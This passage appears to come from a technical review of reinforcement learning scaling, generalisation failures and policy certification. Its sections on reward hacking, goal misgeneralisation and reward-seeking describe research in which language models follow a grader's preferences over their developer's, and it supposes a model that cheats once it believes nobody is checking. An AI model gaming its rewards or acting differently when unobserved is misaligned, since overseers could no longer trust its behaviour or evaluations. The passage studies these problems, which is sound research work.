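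To supply what was missing, Wang and Chen searched pretraining data for passages containing the failure phrases, trained the starting model on 35 million tokens of this text, and then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings. As a control, they trained it on the same amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The targeted text gave better results than the control in 10 of 11 comparisons.

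The gains were small. Among the cases repeated with three seeds, the one with the largest advantage had an accuracy of 38.2% with the targeted text, 36.2% with the control and 37.4% with no extra pretraining. Results typically varied by about one point between seeds. For another model, pass@32 on a set of competition problems was 91.2% at the start, 90.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92.2% with the targeted text added.

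The repair worked much better for missing skills than for unproductive habits. When a four-billion-parameter model's answers contained "the inverse of A", the share that were correct rose from zero to half. When the smaller model's answers contained "Let's recheck", the share rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%, although the model used the phrase more than three times as often. The four-billion-parameter model's average score before reinforcement learning rose from 37.5% to 40.5% with 35 million tokens of text, but fell to 18.8% with a billion.

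## Can a large training run be forecast from small ones?

Nobody can calculate an effective horizon for a full-length video game or a language model's task, but developers can fit a curve to the scores from small training runs and extend it to larger ones. The resulting forecast has no guarantee, so the main evidence for the method is how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

### The sigmoid law

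Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a language model's progress with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). R(C) is the share of answers that are correct. The other four quantities are:

- **R₀**, the score before reinforcement learning
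- **A**, the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute
- **Cmid**, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain
- **B**, which sets how steeply the score rises around that point

Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours the score is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. After 90,000 it is 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + 1/9) = 0.56, and further training can add no more than 0.04.

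Estimating the ceiling and the speed separately helps in choosing between training recipes, because the faster recipe can have the lower ceiling. A second recipe with a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours would be ahead of the first at 10,000 GPU-hours (0.44 against 0.40), level at 20,000 and behind at 90,000 (0.49 against 0.56). Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased the batch size from 768 to 2,048. Training was slower, with the fitted midpoint moving from about 2,500 to 10,900 GPU-hours, but the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645.

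### How well did the forecasts match?

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and set 1,000 problems aside for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the curve fit, because scores follow a different pattern in that period. They then tried many combinations of A and Cmid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

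In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the forecast, and refitting the curve to the whole run changed the estimated ceiling only from 0.645 to 0.655. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the scores up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

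The result depended on the type of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. Excluding data from before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

However, the largest test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The remaining rise was at most about 0.03, so a forecast of no further progress would also have been close. The Scout model had made about 90% of its gain when the fitting stopped. These tests show that the sigmoid can predict how a curve levels off, but they provide less evidence about forecasts made from the steep part of the curve.

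The ceiling is hard to estimate from early scores. If the curve in the example had a ceiling of 1.0 and a midpoint of 20,000 GPU-hours, the score at 1,000 GPU-hours would be 0.238 instead of 0.236, a difference that noise could easily hide. At 90,000 GPU-hours, the score would be 0.85 instead of 0.56.

### Log-linear forecasts

For runs too short to show a ceiling, several groups in 2026 used a simpler law:

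R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/Cref).

Here b sets the rate of improvement, and Cref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. Every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Cheng and colleagues report that Meta found this pattern in the training scores of its Muse Spark model.

The table compares the sigmoid from the example with a log-linear forecast that has the same value and slope at 10,000 GPU-hours.

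| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 20,000 | 0.467 | 0.469 |
| 90,000 | 0.560 | 0.620 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.861 |

The forecasts are almost identical after one doubling, but by 90,000 GPU-hours the log-linear one has passed the true ceiling of 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. Scores in the other run, which included programming problems, levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted the later ones better. For both runs, forecasts were reliable on mathematics benchmarks and less reliable on coding and planning. Average scores were easier to predict than scores on individual benchmarks.

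The fitted ceilings were sometimes meaningless. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid fitted to the mathematics run had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For the mixed run, the ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps.

Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from a simplified model of how training changes a language model's choice of strategy. The derivation supports using either curve over a limited range of compute, but it does not justify treating A as the true limit of performance, because the A in their proof need not equal that limit.

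### Forecasting gains from pretraining

A developer may want a forecast before reinforcement learning begins. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make one in chess, where models can be small and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

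They did this for 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. Two properties of the pretrained model helped predict the results:

- **Pretraining loss**, the error in predicting moves in human games, predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was −0.93 at the smallest reference budget and −0.99 at the largest.
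- **The amount of pretraining data** predicted how quickly the score then improved. The logarithm of the number of tokens had a correlation of 0.84 with the gain per tenfold increase in compute.

Better-pretrained models therefore tended to reach higher scores and gain more from extra reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier evidence on the starting policy's coverage.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. All the checkpoints came from one model, whose loss fell as the amount of data grew, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more data.

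The relationship between pretraining data and later improvement was weaker on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve. The relationship is for accuracy on a single attempt. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

### Value-based agents in simulated control

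Agents that learn Q-values have a reputation for unpredictable training. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with SAC and two newer algorithms. It forecast how much data and compute an agent needs to reach a given score, rather than the score itself.

The main setting is the replay ratio, σ. More updates per environment step extract more from the data, but cost more compute. The data requirement follows

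D(σ) = Dmin + (β/σ)^α,

where Dmin is the amount of data needed however often the network updates, and α and β come from the fit. Suppose Dmin is 200,000 steps, α is 0.5, and the second term is 400,000 steps when σ is 1. The agent then needs 600,000 steps at σ = 1 and 300,000 at σ = 16. Halving the data raises the number of updates from 600,000 to 4.8 million.

Rybkin and colleagues used small runs to find the best batch size and learning rate, both of which fell as σ rose. They then fitted the best σ as a function of the total budget, leaving out the two largest budgets. The fitted curve also predicted good values of σ for those two budgets.

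*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) added network size to the law. Averaged over four tasks, its predictions of how much data was needed were off by 10.0% for the settings used in the fit, 14.9% for settings in between and 18.0% for settings outside that range. Using extra compute only for more updates required 26% more data on average than the recommended mix of updates and network size, and using it only for larger networks required 11% more.

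The best batch size depended on network size, varying by a factor of about 40 at the highest replay ratio. With a small network, a large batch reduced the error on the training data but could increase it on held-out data. To find out why, Fu and colleagues trained a second network only to match the targets produced by the first. Its held-out error was higher when the first network was small, even if the second was large. The small network's bootstrapped targets were therefore a major cause of the higher held-out error, and large batches make a network fit these poor targets more closely.

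A developer who tunes the batch size on a small network and keeps it for a large one may therefore get a misleading forecast. The fitted values also vary between tasks, so a new task needs its own small runs.

### Rankings that change with more data

Developers often use small experiments to decide which algorithm deserves a large budget. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows that the ranking of algorithms can change with the amount of training. Its Atari experiments compare a dueling network, which estimates a state's value and each action's advantage separately, with C51, QRDQN and IQN, which learn the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The algorithms that learn distributions do better with 200 million frames. The table shows results after only 100,000 environment steps, on a scale where 0 is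 random play and 1 is human level.

| Algorithm | Median across games | Mean across games |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 |

Dueling has by far the highest median, but C51 has a slightly higher mean, so the evidence of a reversal is stronger for QRDQN and IQN. Hyperparameters may also have contributed, because at the small budget Korkmaz gave every algorithm the settings of DrQ. DrQ is built on a dueling network, so its settings may suit dueling best.

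The size of DrQ's improvement depended on the algorithm it was compared with. The DrQ paper reported that DrQ beat a data-efficient version of Rainbow by 82%. Korkmaz found that DrQ beat the plain dueling network, which the paper had not tested, by only 11%.

She also gives a theoretical reason for reversals. For agents with linear Q-functions, she uses a known bound on the total reward lost over K episodes, which grows roughly like

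d√K + √d·I·K,

where d is the number of features and I measures how badly the features fit the task. Suppose a small model has d = 25 and I = 0.02, while a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 3,500 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After 100 million, it gives about 10 million and 2 million. The small model has less to learn, but its poor fit keeps costing it reward.

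The bound describes the hardest environments in a class, so it does not prove that this is why the Atari rankings changed. It does show that rankings can reverse even when the larger model fits the task better.

These results are compatible with the successful forecasts for language models, which covered only a two- to threefold increase. The larger Atari budget is 500 times the smaller one, since each action is repeated for four frames and 100,000 steps are therefore 400,000 frames. A curve fitted to results at several budgets can also predict that one algorithm will overtake another, which a ranking at a single budget cannot.

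### What the curves cannot foresee

Developers cannot predict a later collapse from a smooth curve alone. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit. Once 10% to 15% of answers hit the limit, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Developers can monitor that share separately. Another method, GSPO, sometimes diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger Scout model, so a remedy that works on a small model may fail on a larger one.

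Value-based agents can also fail suddenly, as Bu and colleagues' large critic networks did. A forecast based only on runs that did not fail would miss this risk.

Changing the training recipe can also invalidate a forecast. In one recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final recipe, which combined it with several other improvements.

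A forecast for one kind of problem may not apply to others. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches kept improving on held-out problems from the training set while stalling on other benchmarks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, its score rose from 75.5% to 87.4% on the MATH500 benchmark but fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on a tool-use test. A Gemma model trained on the same problems improved on the tool-use test, from 43.3% to 52.6%.

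Forecasting is hardest for a task the agent has not yet begun to solve. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, a test of 16,000 answers has a 98% chance of containing no success. Small runs may then produce only zeros, which are consistent with a success rate that is about to rise or one that never will. More training data may not help, as Park and colleagues found on the cube task.

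## Why do agents that did well in training fail in use?

A training score measures performance only in the situations that came up in training. An agent can fail in new situations that call for different behaviour, even if its training went perfectly. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's average score in training situations and its average score in new ones.

### Memorised levels

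An Atari game normally starts the same way every time, so a high score may come from memorised moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games to separate skill from memory. A program generates each level's layout, graphics and enemies, so the supply of new levels is nearly endless.

"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels, then tested it on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. An agent trained on 100 levels spends an average of two million steps on each, which is plenty of time to memorise it, while an agent trained on 100,000 levels spends only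 2,000 steps on each.

In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels raised the training score too. The opposite usually happens in supervised learning, where a larger training set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels acting as a curriculum.

In another experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, much as in Atari games. Every episode began at the first level, and the agent moved on only when it completed a level. Agents became competent at the first several levels, which looked like real progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

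Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. In 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used altered Atari games to show that it persisted.

### Why seeing the whole screen is not enough

Memorisation only partly explains these failures. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that training on a limited number of levels makes a task partially observable, even if the agent sees everything in each level. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in because its experience fits more than one.

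Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a prize at one end. A symbol on the wall indicates which end, and the episode continues until the agent finds the prize or runs out of time. The agent learns what ten symbols mean in training, but then encounters an eleventh in use.

An agent that treats its best guess as certain walks to one end and stays there even if the prize is missing, because the symbol hasn't changed, so its guess hasn't either. It succeeds half the time. An agent that allowed for being wrong would then try the other end and always succeed. Unlike an agent that knew all the symbols, it would need to remember which end it had already tried. Otherwise it would head back to the empty end as soon as it left.

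The agent never learns to turn round in training, because its guesses about the ten familiar symbols are always right. A policy can therefore be optimal on every training level and still be poor for an agent that doesn't know the next level's rules. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, an MDP that is partially observable because of the agent's own uncertainty. Their algorithm approximates a solution with an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. It generalised significantly better on Procgen than earlier methods.

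### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Training on more levels does not help if they all share the same coincidence. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, so an agent that learns to get the coin earns the same reward as one that learns to go to the right-hand end.

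*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained PPO on this game and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. It distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

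The success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will touch many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap in ordinary Procgen games. The agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 3.6-point difference may come entirely from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

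A little variation in the coin's position during training helped much more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent could then handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

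Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Can anyone predict the goal an agent will learn?

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, but it is hard to predict which goals those are. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour.

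Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents with PPO on images, but found that shape generally mattered more than colour in their own mazes. Their agents learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a second one. Afterwards, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

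The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent and used the scores to predict which object of an unseen pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right 90% of the time. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

To predict these preferences from the training history, they model an agent as having one value per feature. An object's value v is the sum of its features' values, and the agent reaches it, when it is the only object, with probability

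e^v / (1 + e^v).

Training on an object raises its features' values until v reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and the target is 4, training works like this:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

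The red diamond starts the second stage with a value of 2 because it is red, so training has to add only 2 more, split equally between "red" and "diamond". After this stage, the agent reaches red diamonds 98% of the time. But given a choice between a black cross and a black diamond, where black has no value, it picks the cross 73% of the time, even though its most recent training was all on diamonds.

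The full model also allows features to be learned at different speeds and training on one feature to affect another. It has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effect of order properly. They also used only one kind of network, one algorithm and one seed per agent. As of 2026, goal misgeneralisation is partly predictable in small mazes, but nobody has shown the same for large systems.

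### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

An opponent can search for situations that never came up in training. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly from games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues left KataGo unchanged and trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

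The attacking program won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious mistakes, not by playing Go well. KataGo typically misjudged the safety of a large ring-shaped group of stones. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's average strength did not indicate this weakness. In self-play, neither side has much reason to aim for such odd positions, so KataGo had little chance to learn to handle them.

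Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against newly trained opponents:

| Defence | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but most of the effective new attacks exploited variations of the same ring-shaped weakness. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples and not the general rule. This is discouraging for other applications, because Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and programs whose normal play is superhuman.

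### From simulator to robot

Developers often train robots in simulators, where falls do no damage and a thousand copies can run at once. But no simulator gets friction, delays and sensor noise exactly right, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) measured the effect using policies trained in simulation for a five-fingered robot hand, which had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. One policy trained with friction, masses, sensor noise and other properties varying from episode to episode, a technique called domain randomisation, while another trained with these properties fixed.

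On the real hand, the policy trained with variation reached a median of 13 targets in a row, and the one trained without it reached a median of 0. The second policy had learned to handle one set of physical conditions, which the real hand did not match. The first had to work under many sets of conditions, so the real hand differed less from what it was trained on. Training with variation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three without it. The resulting policy still did worse on the real hand than in simulation, where it typically reached the limit of 50 targets.

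Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) took another approach in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They flew their drone, Swift, on the real track, measured how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's, and trained it further in a simulation that included those differences. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. This worked because the developers could measure the differences on the track where they would race. They warn that the system can fail if the surroundings look different from those in training, for example because the lighting has changed.

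### The boat that never finished the race

An agent can also earn a high reward while failing at what its designers wanted. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. Without finishing the race, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

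Nothing had changed between training and use, and the agent was good at the task as the score defined it. According to DeepMind (2020), the points for targets had changed which policy was optimal. The potential-based shaping described earlier would have avoided this, because it gives no extra reward for completing a full circle.

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports that recent language models still do it.

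Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. The boat had no concept of a reward, so it was hacking its reward but not seeking it. A language model that decided against cheating on a programming task because it expected a grader to notice would be seeking reward without hacking it, and might cheat once it believed that nobody was checking.

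### Which traits spread during varied training

Reward-seeking could spread through training even if no developer intends to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance(weight, trait) / average weight,

where the weight is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an answer, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

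Suppose 20% of a model's answers have some trait, such as a confident tone. Those answers are correct 60% of the time, and the others 40%. If an update gives correct answers a weight of 1.1 and wrong ones a weight of 1, the trait's share rises from 20% to 20.3%. If training continues until every answer is correct, the share reaches 27%, although the reward never depended on tone. The experiments in *Trait Hitchhiking* show the same pattern in a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became less common, though a trait has to appear in some answers before it can spread.

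In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models, and hope it will let developers find and address the root causes of unwanted traits.

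Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when training should favour reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts with 100 times the weight of a general strategy, and each update in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in that environment, the trick still has 100 times the weight, because both strategies succeed every time. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick succeeds in only 100 updates. The general strategy succeeds in all 1,000 and ends up with about 77 times the weight of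 any one trick. This assumes that learning the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain coding style and that its developer or users preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows how far the model follows its grader's preference over that of its developer or users.

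This difference tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences between other authorities stayed near zero. In two tests of honesty, the later version's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the coding experiment's basic method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Neither study compared more varied with less varied training, so neither directly tests the hypothesis in *Physics of RL*.

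If the hypothesis is right, varied training has a drawback. Placing coins randomly stops an agent from relying on the right-hand wall, but training a language model on a wide range of graded tasks may teach it to rely on the grader.

### What a bound on training return leaves open

A bound on training return limits an average over the training situations, so an agent can do badly in rare situations without moving the average much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour on at most a share ε of training levels and on a share β of levels in use. Suppose also that on each such level an agent can pursue the substitute perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best return on the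 intended goal. Then some policy comes within ε of the best training return, but in use it pursues the substitute perfectly and falls more than β × C short of the best return on the intended goal.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training levels and 90% of levels in use. An agent that always goes to the corner loses 0.8 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so its average loss is 0.008 in training and 0.72 in use. This agent would satisfy a guarantee that training ends within 0.01 of the optimum. The theorem shows only that such a policy can meet the guarantee. Training often finds a better one, as Langosco and colleagues showed by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels.

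A training bound does carry over if the shift is limited. If no situation is more than κ times as likely in use as in training, then

average loss in use ≤ κ × average loss in training.

In the cheese example, κ is 90, so a training loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss in use is at most 0.9. To guarantee a loss of 0.05 in use, the training loss would have to be below 0.0006. If a situation never occurred in training, such as an unseen Procgen level or a real hand whose friction the simulator never produced, κ is infinite and the bound gives no information. An opponent like the one KataGo faced looks for such situations. Certificates for trained agents therefore have to state which shifts they cover.

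Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst case instead. An adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent learns to reduce that shortfall. They prove that if the agent's largest shortfall on any level is close to the smallest achievable, the agent cannot misgeneralise badly under any mix of those levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always get the largest shortfall that low, and some agents still pursued the wrong goal.

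The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can generate, and it assumes the reward is correct on all of them. It would not have helped with the boat, because the return counted targets rather than finished races. The boat's return was high in the same game it trained on, where κ is 1 and a bound on the return would have held exactly.

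## What can be proved about a trained agent before it is deployed?

After training, a developer can freeze the policy and examine it. Sample-complexity bounds do not help here because they describe the learning algorithm rather than the particular policy it returned. Methods for certifying the policy range from repeated testing, which requires few assumptions, to formal verification, which requires a correct model of the whole environment.

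### Repeated trials

The simplest certificate comes from running the policy many times and counting failures. Suppose it fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is ln 20 rounded. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.99%. A single failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At one minute per trial, that is 5.7 years of continuous testing on one robot.

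Most robotics studies run far fewer trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, put the usual number at 20 to 40. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

This limit requires no knowledge of the network, the environment or the horizon, but the trials must be a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. As with the earlier bound on training loss, a shift that makes some situations up to κ times as likely multiplies the limit by κ. Searching for failures can find them sooner, but the formula does not apply to the results because a search does not sample situations at their natural rate.

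The limit also applies only to a policy chosen before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies that each fail 1% of the time, and certifies any that completes 300 trials without a failure. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. To keep the overall risk of a wrong certificate at 5%, the developer can allow each policy only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which requires about 600 trials per policy without a failure. Any further training changes the policy, so the trials must be repeated.

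### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Simulated trials are much cheaper than real ones, but the simulator's errors bias the result. Badithela and colleagues correct for this with a method called SureSim. They run the policy on a small set of objects both in reality and in simulation, and on many more objects in simulation only. Their estimate of the average real score is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) on the paired objects.

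If the policy averages 0.80 in simulation and its real scores on the paired objects average 0.06 lower than its simulated ones, the estimate is 0.74. Its confidence interval is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

One test of this method used a robot arm that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate and now had to do the same with other objects. The arm attempted each of 60 real objects from five positions. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width took about a quarter fewer real trials than it would have without simulation. With a second, more general policy, the reduction was about a fifth.

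More simulation can narrow the interval only so far, because the correction comes only from the paired objects. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must be above 0.5. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.59 in the two successful tests, and −0.05 in a third test, where the simulator gave no benefit.

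The guarantee assumes that the paired objects and the extra simulated objects are random samples from the same population. In these experiments, the extra objects came from a separate library of 3D models that the researchers had filtered to resemble the real ones, so the assumption held only roughly. The interval also applies only to the average score, which a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts would hardly affect.

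### Evaluating a policy from another policy's records

Sometimes nobody can safely test a new policy, for example because it chooses medical treatments. Off-policy evaluation estimates its return from the logged decisions of a different policy. The classic method, importance sampling, multiplies the return of each logged episode by a weight,

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)],

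where π is the new policy and π_b is the one that produced the log. Episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce count for more. The weighted average is correct on average, as long as the logging policy sometimes does everything that the new policy might do.

The importance sampling estimate can have high variance. Suppose the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability for 20 steps, the new policy is deterministic, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A logged episode matches the new policy at every step with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Matching episodes get a weight of 1,048,576, and all others get 0. With 100,000 logged episodes, there is a 91% chance that none match and the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches and its return is 1, the estimate is about 10.5, more than ten times the highest possible return.

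Less extreme policies have the same problem over longer episodes. If the new policy is at most C times as likely as the old one to choose any action, the weights can reach C^T over T steps, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025). With C = 1.1, that is about 6.7 over 20 steps and about 190 million over 200.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem and proposed weighting single steps by the ratio of how often the two policies visit a state and take an action there. Suppose an agent's action determines which of two rooms it will be in next. A random policy spends a quarter of its time on each combination of room and action. A policy that always stays in the first room spends all its time on one combination, so the weight for that combination is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4, however long the episode.

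These ratios are hard to estimate when the transition probabilities are unknown, and they can still be large. In the 20-cell corridor with dead ends, random play hardly ever reaches the last cell, so the weight there is enormous. No weighting method can make up for having almost no information about that cell in the log.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) and *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) compare several ways of computing intervals for such estimates. Two of these methods were designed to avoid the exponential weights. *CoinDICE* (2020) corrects for how often each policy visits a situation, and can be used when the logging policy is unknown. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) uses no importance weights. Its interval runs from the lowest to the highest return given by any Q-function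 that fits the log within the margin allowed for chance.

| Interval | Main assumptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over whole episodes | Known logging policy, independent episodes | Can widen exponentially with the horizon |
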